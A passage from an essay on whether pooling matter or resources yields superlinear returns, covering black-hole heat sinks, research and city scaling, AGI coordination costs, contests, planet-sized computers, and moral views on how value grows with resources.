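A civilization with a deadline has to run its radiator hotter. The following is a rough estimate that combines the absorption formula with Landauer's principle, and neither paper makes it. Suppose a civilization has a hole of mass M, converts a similar mass of other material entirely into energy, and must send all of that energy to the hole as heat within a time t. Suppose also that the radiator is much hotter than the hole, so that the hole's own radiation is negligible. Then

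Mc²/t = σT⁴ × 108πG²M²/c⁴, so T is proportional to (Mt)^(−1/4)

The number of erasures is Mc²/(kT ln 2), which is proportional to M^(5/4) t^(1/4).

The exponent falls from 2 to 1.25. Doubling both the hole and the material multiplies the number of erasures by 2.38 instead of 4, so two equal owners who pool get 19 per cent more than they would apart, compared with 100 per cent more under the square law. Waiting longer helps only a little, since waiting sixteen times as long doubles the number of erasures. If t grows as M³, the formula gives M² again, as expected.

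Deadlines also make owners who share a hole reduce each other's returns. If a mass m, much smaller than the hole's mass M, becomes heat, the same reasoning gives a number of erasures proportional to m^(3/4) M^(1/2) t^(1/4). Erasures still increase with the hole's mass, but now only as its square root. Doubling the heat multiplies erasures by only 1.68, because everyone's radiator has to run hotter. Without a deadline, small owners could share a large hole with nearly linear returns.

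A worse problem is that, over ten billion years, the open sky is a much better sink than the hole. To radiate the energy of one solar mass of fuel into a hole of one solar mass in that time, the radiator would have to be at about 11 million K. With 100 billion solar masses of each, it would still be at about 19,000 K. A sphere with a radius about 66 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun could radiate a solar mass of energy into space over the same period at 300 K, allowing some 36,000 times as many erasures as the hole would. A civilization could also build radiators in proportion to its material. Each square metre would then carry the same load however large the stock was, so the temperature would stay the same and the returns would be linear. The exponent of 1.25 comes from the hole's absorbing area growing as M².

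Radiation may not be the only way to deliver entropy. *Temperature of a spinning black hole via a simple derivation* (2026) describes an idealized engine that fills a movable box with radiation far from a black hole and uses the hole as its cold reservoir. If a civilization lowers such a box slowly on a rope, its weight does work on the way down, so the contents have little energy left when they fall in with their entropy. The estimate above does not cover this method, but it would require a box and rope light and strong enough to hang just above the horizon.

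Radiating waste heat to the sky also involves a trade-off between speed and the total number of erasures. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization the size of a supercluster that uses up all its ordinary matter. At 10^−8 K, it would perform about 10^93 erasures over 5.7 × 10^44 years. Near the final background temperature, it would perform 10^115, but it would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each one.

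Owners short of building material would not want a cold radiator. Wright studied Dyson spheres, which are shells or swarms of machinery that capture a star's light, and found that the best use of a limited mass is generally a small, hot sphere. Halving the radius of a thin shell cuts the material needed to a quarter, and the shell still catches all the light. Its temperature rises by a factor of about 1.4, so it performs about 29 per cent fewer erasures in total, but nearly three times as many per kilogram of machinery.

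### Uses that favour small holes

Combining black holes is a mistake if their owner wants to read information back out of them, because larger holes take longer to read. Dvali and Osmanov (2023), in *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, argue that advanced civilizations would use black holes as quantum memories because no other object of the same size can store as much. But the more bits a hole stores, the smaller the energy difference between a bit's two states, and a smaller difference takes longer to detect. They estimate that reading the information takes about (S/k) × R/c, where S is the hole's entropy and R its radius. Since S grows as M² and R as M, where M is the hole's mass, this time grows as M³ and is about as long as the hole takes to lose half its mass by evaporating.

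| Arrangement | Bits stored | Time to process them | Bits processed per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten holes of mass 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| One hole of mass 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Dvali and Osmanov conclude that such civilizations would build many small black holes, which would emit detectable high-energy radiation. They calculate that a hole with a processing time of about one second would have a mass of 1,200 tonnes. Making one would take as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in about a week.

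Their argument applies to owners who are short of space or time. An owner short of mass might not use a black hole at all. Gurses calculates that a hole stores more than one bit per proton or neutron only if its mass exceeds 1.6 × 10^10 kilograms. At one bit per proton or neutron, 1,200 tonnes of ordinary matter would therefore hold about 13,000 times as much as the 1,200-tonne hole. A large hole's long processing time makes it a poor computer, but doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to dispose of entropy and never needs the contents back.

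Small black holes might also supply the energy. The square law assumes that a civilization can convert matter entirely into energy. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), Olson suggests that it could in principle do this by feeding matter into microscopic black holes and running heat engines on their Hawking radiation. By comparison, Gurses gives figures of 5.7 per cent of the mass for matter spiralling into a black hole that does not spin and 32 per cent for one that spins nearly as fast as possible. Olson offers his process only as an illustration. He warns that nobody has worked out the thermodynamics of feeding so small a hole, and calls his estimates of how fast a civilization could consume mass "effectively pure guesses".

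A black hole gives off less power from evaporation as it grows. By Dvali and Osmanov's formula, a hole of a million tonnes would lose half its mass in about 22 years, giving off an average of 6 × 10^16 watts, more than 3,000 times humanity's present energy supply. A hole twice as heavy would last eight times as long and give a quarter of the power. If two owners each had a small hole of equal mass, merging them would cut their combined output to an eighth. If they used some holes for power and others as sinks, they would do better to merge only the sinks.

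*Effect of finite-size heat source's heat capacity on the efficiency* (2019) analyses an engine that runs between a small, hot black hole and a large, cold one. As heat flows, the small hole gets hotter and the large one colder, so the engine runs until the small hole is gone. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so if the holes start with masses of 3 and 4 and the engine creates no new entropy, the remaining hole has a mass of 5 (3² + 4² = 5²). The engine has then turned 2 of the small hole's 3 units of mass into work, an efficiency of 67 per cent, whereas the limit calculated from the initial temperatures alone would be 25 per cent.

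## What else could make a large holding worth more than its parts?

The square law matters only to owners who send entropy into black holes. Other owners may still gain from size, for the same reasons that large factories and cities often outproduce small ones. Most of these gains shrink as a holding grows, and owners can get some of them without combining any material.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

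Fixed overheads, such as the one unit per operation in the earlier example, matter most to small owners. If the overhead is F and each further unit of material yields one unit of output, an owner with m units of material gets m − F units of output, or nothing if m is below F. The local exponent (the exponent at size m) is m/(m − F).

| Material held | Local exponent | Doubling m multiplies output by | Gain if two such owners combine |
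|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5F | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 2F | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 10F | 1.11 | 2.11 | 5.6% |
| 100F | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.5% |

Two owners with 0.6F each can produce nothing separately but 0.2F together, so they have a strong reason to pool their resources, while owners with 100F each have almost no reason to do so.

Projects that come in whole units have a similar effect. An owner with enough material for 1.6 telescopes can build only one, but two such owners can build three together instead of two. If each has enough for 100.6 telescopes, they can build 201 together instead of 200.

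Fixed costs therefore matter at astronomical scale only if F is itself astronomical. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, sketches such a project, a computer called Chronos made by collapsing a star cluster with about 500,000 times the Sun's mass. The owner of a single star could not begin it. But Sandberg also remarks that a smaller, self-supporting sphere of the same dense matter would turn power into computation more efficiently, so an owner who wanted computation, rather than Chronos in particular, would have no threshold to cross.

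### Knowledge that everyone can use at once

A design is also a fixed cost, but one design can serve any number of factories. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this fact. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) calls a good nonrival if one person's use of it in no way limits another's.

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk. A factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 disks a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer's text has 2 trillion, which would be the figure in bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles output using the same design, so doubling the rival inputs is enough to double output. If the firm had also spent twice as long on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte disk, its two factories would make 6 million megabytes, three times the original output for twice the inputs, which is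 an exponent of 1.58. The numbers are invented, and the argument proves only that the exponent is above 1 as long as further knowledge has some value.

To put a figure on this, economists need to know how much more knowledge a larger population produces. In the model in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), output per person eventually rises in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power γ. If a fixed share of the population does research, total output then rises in proportion to population raised to the power 1 + γ. Jones uses γ = 1/3, so doubling the population multiplies total output by 2.52, but he says that other values are certainly possible.

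The exponent would be higher if ideas didn't get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared the growth of American productivity with the research effort behind it. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold, while growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In Jones's model, γ = λσ/β, where λ measures how much additional researchers speed up discovery, σ how much ideas raise output, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The total exponent is 1 + γ, so it stays above 1 however large β is. With λ and σ both set to 1, Jones's estimate of β = 3 for the whole economy gives γ = 1/3. The estimate for chips, 0.2, would give a total exponent of 6, and those for corn and soybeans, 6 or 7, would give about 1.15.

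A much longer record also suggests that more people produce more knowledge. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of how many others there are, and that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The percentage growth rate of the population should then be proportional to its size, which is faster than exponential growth. Historical estimates roughly fit this prediction. Population grew by 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.073 per cent a year from then until 1600, and by about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Growth has since stopped rising with population, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes, which lead people to have fewer children.

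These data do not yield a reliable exponent. In one calculation, Kremer assumes that modern technology improves by 2 per cent a year while population grows by 1 per cent. If population growth causes all of the improvement, technology rises as the square of population, and doubling the population and everything it works with would multiply output by eight. Jones attributes growth of only about 1 per cent a year to ideas. He infers that the number of researchers has grown by 3 per cent a year, because a rising share of people do research. Much the same history can therefore support a total exponent of 3 or 4/3, depending on which other causes of growth one counts.

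Kremer also uses a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off several regions from one another for about ten thousand years.

| Region | People per km² around 1500 | Population around 1500 | Land, km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 4.85 | 407 million | 84 million |
| Americas | 0.36 | 14 million | 38 million |
| Australia | 0.026 | 200,000 | 7.7 million |
| Tasmania | 0.018–0.074 | 1,200–5,000 | 68,000 |
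| Flinders Island | 0 | 0 | 680 |

In 1500 the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. If area had no effect, the chance of that would be 1 in 120. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the last people on Flinders Island died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The Old World had 11 times Australia's land and about 2,000 times its population, which corresponds to population rising with land area to the power of 3.2. Between Tasmania and Australia, the exponent is only about 0.8 to 1.1. Kremer's model predicts that additional land has more effect in large regions, but with so few regions, differences in soil and climate could account for much of the variation.

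The advantage of size in this experiment depended on isolation. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire, which has more people, because Belgium can use technology that others invented. Owners who exchange designs benefit from a large population of inventors while keeping their material apart. A design can also be excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it, for instance by encrypting a program. Knowledge therefore gives owners a reason to trade or share information, and possibly to withhold it, but no reason to put their matter in one place.

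The exponents also describe people rather than mass, so they apply to material only if an owner with more of it can support more research, as would be the case if machines did the research. They also last only while something useful is left to discover. A civilization that already knew the best way to do everything would get exactly twice the output from twice the inputs, as with Romer's second factory.

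### Cities

People who live close together may also produce more than the same number spread out. The physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues measured how various quantities grow with a city's population in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). A later attempt to explain the pattern through networks of social contacts, *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008), lists exponents from their work:

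| Quantity | Exponent | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | +21% |
| GDP | 1.15 | +11% |
| Total wages | 1.12 | +9% |
| Road surface | 0.83 | −11% |

Larger cities thus appear to produce more per person with less infrastructure per person. The exponents for output are only slightly above 1, but the gains would add up over a wide range of city sizes. With an exponent of 1.15, a city ten times as large produces 41 per cent more per person.

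Critics of this research point out that the exponents depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Suppose output per worker is the same everywhere, but the boundary of the larger city leaves out a fifth of the people who work there. Its output per counted person will be 25 per cent higher, which is enough to produce an apparent exponent of 1.10 over a tenfold range of city size. Bettencourt and West themselves say in *A unified theory of urban living* (2010) that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for cities developing as fast as those of China and India, where data are poor.

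Even if the measurement is correct, it doesn't establish the cause. If ambitious people move to large cities, wages there will be higher even if living in them makes nobody more productive. Merging two small cities would then gain nothing. Any part of the effect that comes from contact between people should weaken once a settlement is too large for its inhabitants to meet, so the studies offer little support for an exponent of 1.15 across a planet, let alone a galaxy.

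### Cheaper coordination

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, explains why companies usually stop growing long before they own everything. Large companies spread their fixed costs more widely, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, because employees have their own aims and hide information from one another. AGI (artificial general intelligence) would be software able to do any intellectual work that people do. Dai argues that if every worker in a company were an AGI serving the same person's aims, most of these coordination costs would disappear and companies could grow much larger. Considering output alone, he sees no reason why one AGI shouldn't control everything.

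One of his examples is a merger of monopolies. Suppose a monopolist sells a part to a second monopolist, who sells the finished product. Buyers want 12 − P units at price P, and production costs nothing. The first company does best by charging 6 for the part. The second then charges 9 for the product and sells 3 units, and together they earn 27. A merged company would charge 6, sell 6 units and earn 36, and its customers would be better off too. But the gain comes from removing one markup. Two such merged companies in separate industries earn twice as much as one, so returns are linear after that. The original companies could get the same gain by contract, if the first sold the part at cost in exchange for a fixed fee.

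Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that moving information around takes effort even when everyone shares the same aims. His difficulty in large companies had been that the plan was too large and complex for him to understand, not that he disagreed with it. Dai answered that a company with loyal staff could run its divisions as if they were separate firms, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah objected that such divisions would no longer face competitors whose success or failure shows which methods work, though he guessed this loss would be small. By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Robin Hanson had told him that even agents with identical values might coordinate poorly.

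If Dai is right about divisions, a combined company never has to do worse than its parts would separately, which is superadditivity in the weak sense that allows equality. This does not by itself give an exponent above 1, because removing a disadvantage of size only leaves the returns that were already there. Those returns approach linear with a fixed cost, and might have an exponent of 4/3 with research.

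### Advantage in contests

A larger holding can also help its owner win things from others. Economists often model a contest between two sides with resources m and n by giving the first side a share m^r/(m^r + n^r) of the prize, or that chance of winning all of it. The larger r is, the more an advantage in resources matters. If the sides hold 6 and 4, the larger side's share or chance is 60 per cent when r = 1, 69 per cent when r = 2 and 84 per cent when r = 4.

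The larger side's gain is the smaller side's loss. If the prize is worth 10, the two shares add up to 10 whatever the value of r, and anything the contenders use up fighting over it reduces the total. An owner can therefore have superlinear private returns even when total returns are linear.

Even private returns flatten out. With r = 2, they are superlinear only until the contender has half the prize. If the rival holds 10, doubling from 1 to 2 raises the contender's share from 1.0 to 3.8 per cent, nearly fourfold, but doubling from 10 to 20 raises it from 50 to 80 per cent, a factor of 1.6.

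Contests nevertheless encourage owners to combine. Two owners with 3 units each, facing a rival with 6, each get a sixth of the prize when r = 2. If they combine, they get half between them. Their gain comes entirely from the rival, whose share falls from two thirds to a half, but an observer who saw only the two allies might conclude that pooling had created value. If the rival joined as well, the three would gain nothing in total, because they already had the whole prize between them.

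Dai expects this pressure to act on countries. A country that put its whole economy under a single AGI would outgrow the others, which would have to do the same or lose influence. Shah accepted this for military competition but asked what else countries compete over, since nothing makes a less efficient country disappear. Dai answered that such a country would keep its territory but lose bargaining power, and would eventually have little say in how the universe is used. On that view, countries compete for shares of control, and the total stays the same however productive the winners are.

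### Delay, wiring and heat

Very large computers have drawbacks that grow faster than their size. Sandberg examines these drawbacks in "Jupiter brains", computers as large as planets or larger. One of his examples, Zeus, is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. Light takes about 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface. Zeus's components switch in about a trillionth of a second, so each could perform tens of billions of steps before a signal arrived from the other side.

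The links between processing nodes in Zeus take up some 2,200 times as much room as the nodes themselves, which would fit into a surface layer 1,350 metres thick. Sandberg assumes that each node has 100 links, one of which goes to a distant part of the sphere. If node density stays the same as the sphere grows, the number of nodes grows as the cube of the radius r. The long links also get longer in proportion to r, so their total volume grows as r^4.

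Once wiring fills nearly the whole sphere, the sphere's volume is proportional to the number of nodes times the length of a link. Volume grows as r³ and link length as r, so the number of nodes can grow only as r². If the sphere's density stays the same, its mass grows as r³, so the number of nodes grows as mass to the power 2/3. Doubling the material multiplies the nodes by 1.59, and dividing one such computer into two equal ones would make room for 26 per cent more nodes in total. Links that run through empty space take up room without using material, which would loosen this limit but lengthen the delays.

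Heat also limits a compact computer. A sphere sheds heat only through its surface, which grows as r², so at a fixed temperature the number of bits it can erase per second also grows as mass to the power 2/3. Sandberg calculates that a sphere producing one watt per cubic metre would reach 1,000 K at a radius of 170 kilometres. Spreading the material out avoids the problem. His second example, Uranos, is a swarm of machines around a star. It has about 17 times as much material as Zeus but erases some 30 trillion times as many bits per second. Part of the difference is due to temperature, since Sandberg keeps Zeus at 4 K and Uranos at 395 K. If Zeus were also at 395 K, Uranos would still erase about 20 million times as many. Signals between distant parts of Uranos take an average of 11 minutes.

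Sandberg suggests that a large mind could tolerate such delays by leaving quick decisions to small local parts, much as low-level systems in the human brain react before the person is aware of anything. Parts that communicate less often need less wiring, but they also gain less from belonging to one machine.

The way computers are arranged can determine whether research output grows faster or slower than their mass. Suppose each researcher needs a fixed number of nodes, and output grows as the number of researchers to the power 4/3, as Jones's figure implies. In a single computer filled with wiring, the number of researchers grows as mass to the power 2/3, so output grows as mass to the power 8/9. If the owner instead builds many computers of moderate size and sends finished results between them, the number of researchers grows in proportion to mass, so output grows as mass to the power 4/3.

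## Do agents value more resources in proportion?

The exponents so far describe how much a stock of material can produce. Whether an owner would give anything up for a larger stock also depends on how much they want the extra output, and moral philosophers disagree about that.

Forethought uses gambles to measure how much more valuable one future is than another. Extinction counts as 0, and the best future humanity could realistically achieve counts as 1. If someone is indifferent between a guaranteed future and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, that future is worth 0.3 to them. The method works only for people who can rank any two options and do so consistently. On this measure, the exponent relating value to resources also determines which gambles an agent would accept. For example, an agent with linear values would risk all its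 resources for a chance at 20 times as much whenever the chance of success was above 5 per cent.

### A good society around one star

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live free from war and can do almost anything that harms nobody else. Nature has recovered, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital beings. This society never spreads beyond the solar system.

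On a linear view, where value is proportional to resources, a utopia confined to one star system misses nearly all possible value, because humanity could reach about 10^22 stars. Many people would still call such a future close to ideal. MacAskill imagines a choice between this utopia for certain and a gamble with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is worth about 10^17 times as much as the utopia, even if the utopia makes perfect use of everything around its star.

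The linear answer can seem reckless even when the probabilities are not tiny. Suppose the utopia is staked on a chance of a society 20 times its size. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble is worth taking with a 6 per cent chance of success and a 94 per cent chance of extinction. If value grows as the square root of size, the chance of success has to exceed about 22 per cent. If value grows as the square, anything above 0.25 per cent is enough, so people who dislike the linear answer should object even more to the superlinear one.

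One way to avoid such gambles is to hold that value is *bounded*, meaning that no outcome can be better than some fixed ceiling. If the common-sense utopia is already more than halfway to that ceiling, it is better than any gamble that probably ends in extinction.

How a ceiling on value affects an agent's choices depends on what the ceiling applies to. Forethought argues that it most naturally applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably includes a vast number of alien civilizations. Anything humanity does would then change the total only very slightly, and a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. An agent with this view would therefore treat resources as if their value were linear.

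Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) for several theories on which a population's value is not a sum of individual contributions. One of them is average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare. Suppose ten people have welfare 1. Adding ten more with welfare 1.5 raises the average by 0.25, and adding twenty raises it by 0.33, so the returns diminish quickly. Now suppose another 10,000 people with welfare 1 live far away. Adding twenty people with welfare 1.5 then raises the average almost exactly twice as much as adding ten.

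The straightening works only if the unaffected population is much larger than the one being added. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population, which includes animals and past generations, is at least substantially larger than the present human population. They also cite an estimate that a civilization spread across the stars could support 10^32 century-long lives. Life on Earth alone would probably be too small an unaffected population for an addition of that size, so the argument would then depend on life elsewhere.

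Superlinear views become approximately linear in the same way, although Forethought makes this point only about sublinear views. If the universe's value were the square of the amount of good in it, and the rest of the universe contributed B, adding a small amount m would raise that value by about 2Bm, which is proportional to m. The same arithmetic applies to adding a small mass to a large black hole.

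The ceiling preserves the intuition about the common-sense utopia only if it is low and applies to the difference humanity makes. Views with such a ceiling have trouble combining good things with bad. Forethought compares a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to one with 5 units of good and none of bad. An illustrative function gives x units a value of x/(5 + |x|), which is always below 1.

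| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Value the goods and the bads separately, then add | 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Subtract the bads first, then value the remainder | 0.64 | 0.50 |

With the separate method, a single unit of bad cancels the benefit of doubling the good. Forethought calculates that if civilization filled all 10^22 stars and just one held bad things, the future could lose more than half its achievable value. An agent with this view would have little use for more resources of its own but would care a great deal about how others used theirs. The joint method avoids this but has an odd consequence. If good things exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad things, adding a single utopia around one star would move the future from no better than extinction to more than half the maximum value.

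### The case for linear value

Total utilitarianism, the standard example of a linear view, measures a population's value by its total welfare. Its appeal is clearest when two star systems, each with a billion equally happy people, can never affect each other. If the second system adds less value than the first, someone's life must count for less merely because other people exist elsewhere.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, presents an argument by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that uses this thought to argue against bounded views. Suppose project X has a 99 per cent chance of creating a trillion happy lives, and project Y has a 1 per cent chance of creating a million. X is clearly better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy, which neither project affects, will have a million happy people if and only if X would succeed, and that Y would succeed only if X would fail. Counting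 the distant galaxy, Y guarantees a million lives, while X offers a 99 per cent chance of slightly more than a trillion. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant to the choice, X is still better, so a 99 per cent chance of the far larger population must be better than a certainty of the smaller one.

The same reasoning justifies repeatedly giving up a little more probability for a still larger population. After enough trades, the agent prefers a tiny chance of an enormous population to a million lives for certain. Anyone who wants to stop making these trades has to accept that the right choice here can depend on what is happening in a galaxy nobody can affect.

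Russell doesn't find the argument persuasive, because the principle that distant lives are irrelevant leads to a contradiction. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on without limit. Lotteries X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but create 1, 3, 7 and so on lives instead, so W is better than either. A separate fair coin decides which of X and Y creates 1 life, and the other creates one fewer than twice as many as W. X and Y together therefore always create as many lives as two copies of W. But if distant lives are irrelevant, two copies of W should be better than X and Y together, because W is better than each of them.

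Such a lottery may be impossible. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that we can reach only a finite amount of matter and that it can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so any real decision has finite value at stake. A defender of linear value could therefore restrict the principle to lotteries with finite stakes. However, they concede that current physics might be wrong, which would leave a small probability of unlimited stakes. Their limit is also compatible with any of the curves discussed here, since even a superlinear agent can reach only a finite amount of matter.

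Uncertainty about which view is right may also push an agent towards linear values. Forethought gives an example with equal weight on one unbounded view and two bounded ones. If all three set extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each bounded view, for an average of 0.53. But on this scale, the unbounded view's influence depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to find that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. That discovery would have cut the unbounded view's influence over choices of known size to less than a billionth of what it had been. Forethought finds this absurd and favours scales that give unbounded views more influence.

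Forethought leaves superlinear views out of this comparison. If an agent gave 99 per cent weight to a view that values m units of material at m, and 1 per cent to a view that values them at m², its choices would depend mainly on the second view once m exceeded 99. That threshold is meaningful only if both views measure value in the same unit, and such a unit is hard to choose.

### What very rich agents spend their resources on

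Most people are not utilitarians, and what they want for themselves has limits. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines whether people in a rich future would nevertheless aim at good outcomes. One of its arguments is that people have many preferences and satisfy some of them quickly, so as they get richer, they spend most of each further gain on whichever preference is satisfied most slowly.

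MacAskill represents such a person by U = f(x) + y, where x is spending on themselves, y is spending on altruistic aims, and f flattens out. If f(x) = 10 ln x, for example, the tenth unit of personal spending is worth about as much as a unit spent on others, and later units are worth less. Someone with 5 units spends everything on themselves, while someone with 1,000 units spends 10 on themselves and 990 on others. Doubling the 1,000 units raises U from 1,013 to 2,013. This person values wealth almost linearly, even though most of what they want for themselves is easy to provide.

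The preference that is slowest to be satisfied need not be altruistic. MacAskill mentions people who might want ever more blissful copies of themselves, ever more shrines to their own image, or galaxies to own as collector's items. He also allows for convex preferences, where each further unit is worth more than the last, which would eventually crowd out even linear ones. There is little sign today that wealth makes people more altruistic. He estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. But the argument for linear value requires only that the agent has at least one preference that can never be fully satisfied. An agent whose wants are all bounded would still run out of uses for material.

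### Is a whole worth more than its parts?

Few writers explicitly defend the claim that value rises superlinearly with resources. Sandberg and colleagues remark that it might, but give no argument. The most promising basis for this claim is *holism*, the view that things arranged into a whole can be worth more than the same things separately.

In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) introduces the issue by asking how the value of a life relates to the value of its days. Many people would prefer a life that gets steadily better to one with the same days in reverse order. This suggests that a life's value depends partly on how its days are arranged, and not only on the sum of their values, which would be the simplest answer.

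G. E. Moore gave the classic defence of holism in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He held that there is "no regular proportion" between the value of a whole and the sum of the values of its parts, and he called a whole organic if the two differ. In his main example, a beautiful object that nobody is aware of has little value or none. Being conscious of something may also have little value, since people are often conscious of dull things, but consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable.

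Moore's principle does not imply that value grows faster than size. Suppose a painting in an empty room is worth 0, a person in another room is worth 1, and the two together, with the person looking at the painting, are worth 10. Bringing them together adds 9 without adding any material. A thousand pairs are worth 10,000, and two thousand are worth 20,000. Completing each whole produces a jump in value, as completing a telescope does, but total value grows only in proportion to the number of wholes.

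The principle can also make greater size less valuable. Moore thought that two bad things could form a whole much worse than their sum. If variety matters, as Forethought considers possible, a galaxy full of identical lives may be worth little more than a planet full of them.

Holism produces superlinear returns at every scale only if a single whole keeps growing and its value rises faster than its size. Suppose all value lies in relationships between pairs of people. If everyone knows everyone else, 1,000 people have 499,500 relationships and 2,000 people have about four times as many, so the number of relationships grows roughly as the square of the population. But if each person can sustain only 100 relationships, the totals are 50,000 and 100,000, and growth is linear.

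Sandberg and colleagues point out that distance will eventually cause the parts of an intergalactic civilization to lose contact. If value depends on contact, for instance because it lies in knowledge that the whole civilization shares, expanding far beyond a supercluster of galaxies adds much less. Expansion remains worthwhile if value lies in the happiness or beauty of local things, but then there is no reason to expect value to grow superlinearly.

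Moore's principle is controversial, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on it. The total depends on arrangement even if a sceptic counts the admiration of the painting as a third item, worth 9, and goes on adding up parts, because that item exists only when the viewer and the painting are together. Moore insists that each part has exactly the same value inside the whole as outside it. On this view, two owners who supplied one part each could not settle their shares by asking how valuable each part had become.

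Forethought rejects superlinear views partly because they make the value of one region depend on others, though Russell's result somewhat weakens this objection. It also calls these views "ultra-fanatical", because agents who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster. How fair this is depends on the exponent. For 1 per cent more resources, a linear agent would accept an extinction risk of up to 0.99 per cent, and an agent with an exponent of 2 would accept up to 1.97 per cent. The difference is far larger when the possible gain is large. A linear agent would prefer a gamble on all 10^22 stars to a certain utopia around one of them if the chance of success were above 1 in 10^22, while an agent with an exponent of 2 would need only a chance above 1 in 10^44.

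### Combining the exponents

Total utilitarians might have to accept such gambles even if their moral view is not superlinear. Forethought classes total utilitarianism as linear by assuming that, at large enough scales, twice the resources can support twice as much of whatever is valuable. Under the square law, that assumption fails for an agent whose output depends on disposing of entropy.

If an agent's capacity C grows with material as m^p, and the agent values capacity as C^a, then it values material as m^(pa). This is superlinear only if a is greater than 1/p. For p = 2, a must exceed 0.5, and for the exponent of 1.25 estimated earlier for a civilization that must deliver its heat to a black hole by a deadline, a must exceed 0.8. Dai's caveat that value may not be a linear function of negentropy is therefore important, because a moderately concave valuation is enough to cancel the square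 law.

The table uses p = 2. Its third column describes a single owner whose material doubles. The last two columns describe two owners with equal stocks who combine them and split the capacity evenly, so each gets twice the capacity they would have had alone.

| Value of capacity | Value of material | Doubling one owner's material | Gain to each from pooling | Largest risk of losing everything that each would accept |
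|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | m² | × 4 | +100% | 50% |
| C^0.5 | m | × 2 | +41% | 29% |
| C^0.3 | m^0.6 | × 1.52 | +23% | 19% |
| ln C | 2 ln m | adds 1.39 | adds 0.69 | none |

All four kinds of owner gain from pooling, including those for whom material has diminishing value. Pooling produces a surplus because p is above 1, and anyone who prefers more capacity to less benefits from a share of it. The exponent a affects how much they would risk for that share. If the joint project might fail and leave them with nothing, owners with a = 1 would join at any risk below 50 per cent, whereas owners with a = 0.3 would refuse once the risk exceeded 19 per cent. A logarithmic owner would accept no such risk, because the logarithm falls without limit as capacity approaches zero. (The same differences affect whether owners would rather draw lots for the whole stock than share it.)

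An owner who values capacity logarithmically would make the same choices between gambles on their own stock of material under the square law as if capacity were proportional to mass. This is because the logarithm of m² is 2 ln m, and doubling every value doesn't change which gamble the owner prefers. The owner would still gain from pooling.

Bounded values can be superlinear over part of their range. Suppose an agent values capacity C as C/(C + K), where K is the capacity that gets the agent halfway to the ceiling. If capacity grows as the square of material, C = m², and the agent has reached a fraction v of the ceiling, then the local exponent of value with respect to material is 2(1 − v). Value is therefore superlinear in material until the agent is halfway to the ceiling, and sublinear after that. An agent who thought one star could provide more than half of all achievable value would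 have diminishing returns to every further star, even under the square law.

Owners who care about their position relative to others may not gain from pooling. Suppose capacity is the square of the stock, and two owners hold stocks of 6 and 4. Separately, they have capacities of 36 and 16. If they pool their stocks, they have a capacity of 100, or 60 and 40 when divided in proportion to what each put in. Both have more than before, but the larger owner's lead is still 20, and the ratio between them has fallen from 2.25 to 1.5. The larger owner would be indifferent to this agreement if it wanted the largest possible lead, and would refuse if it cared about the ratio.

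## How large are the gains from pooling, and how can they be divided?

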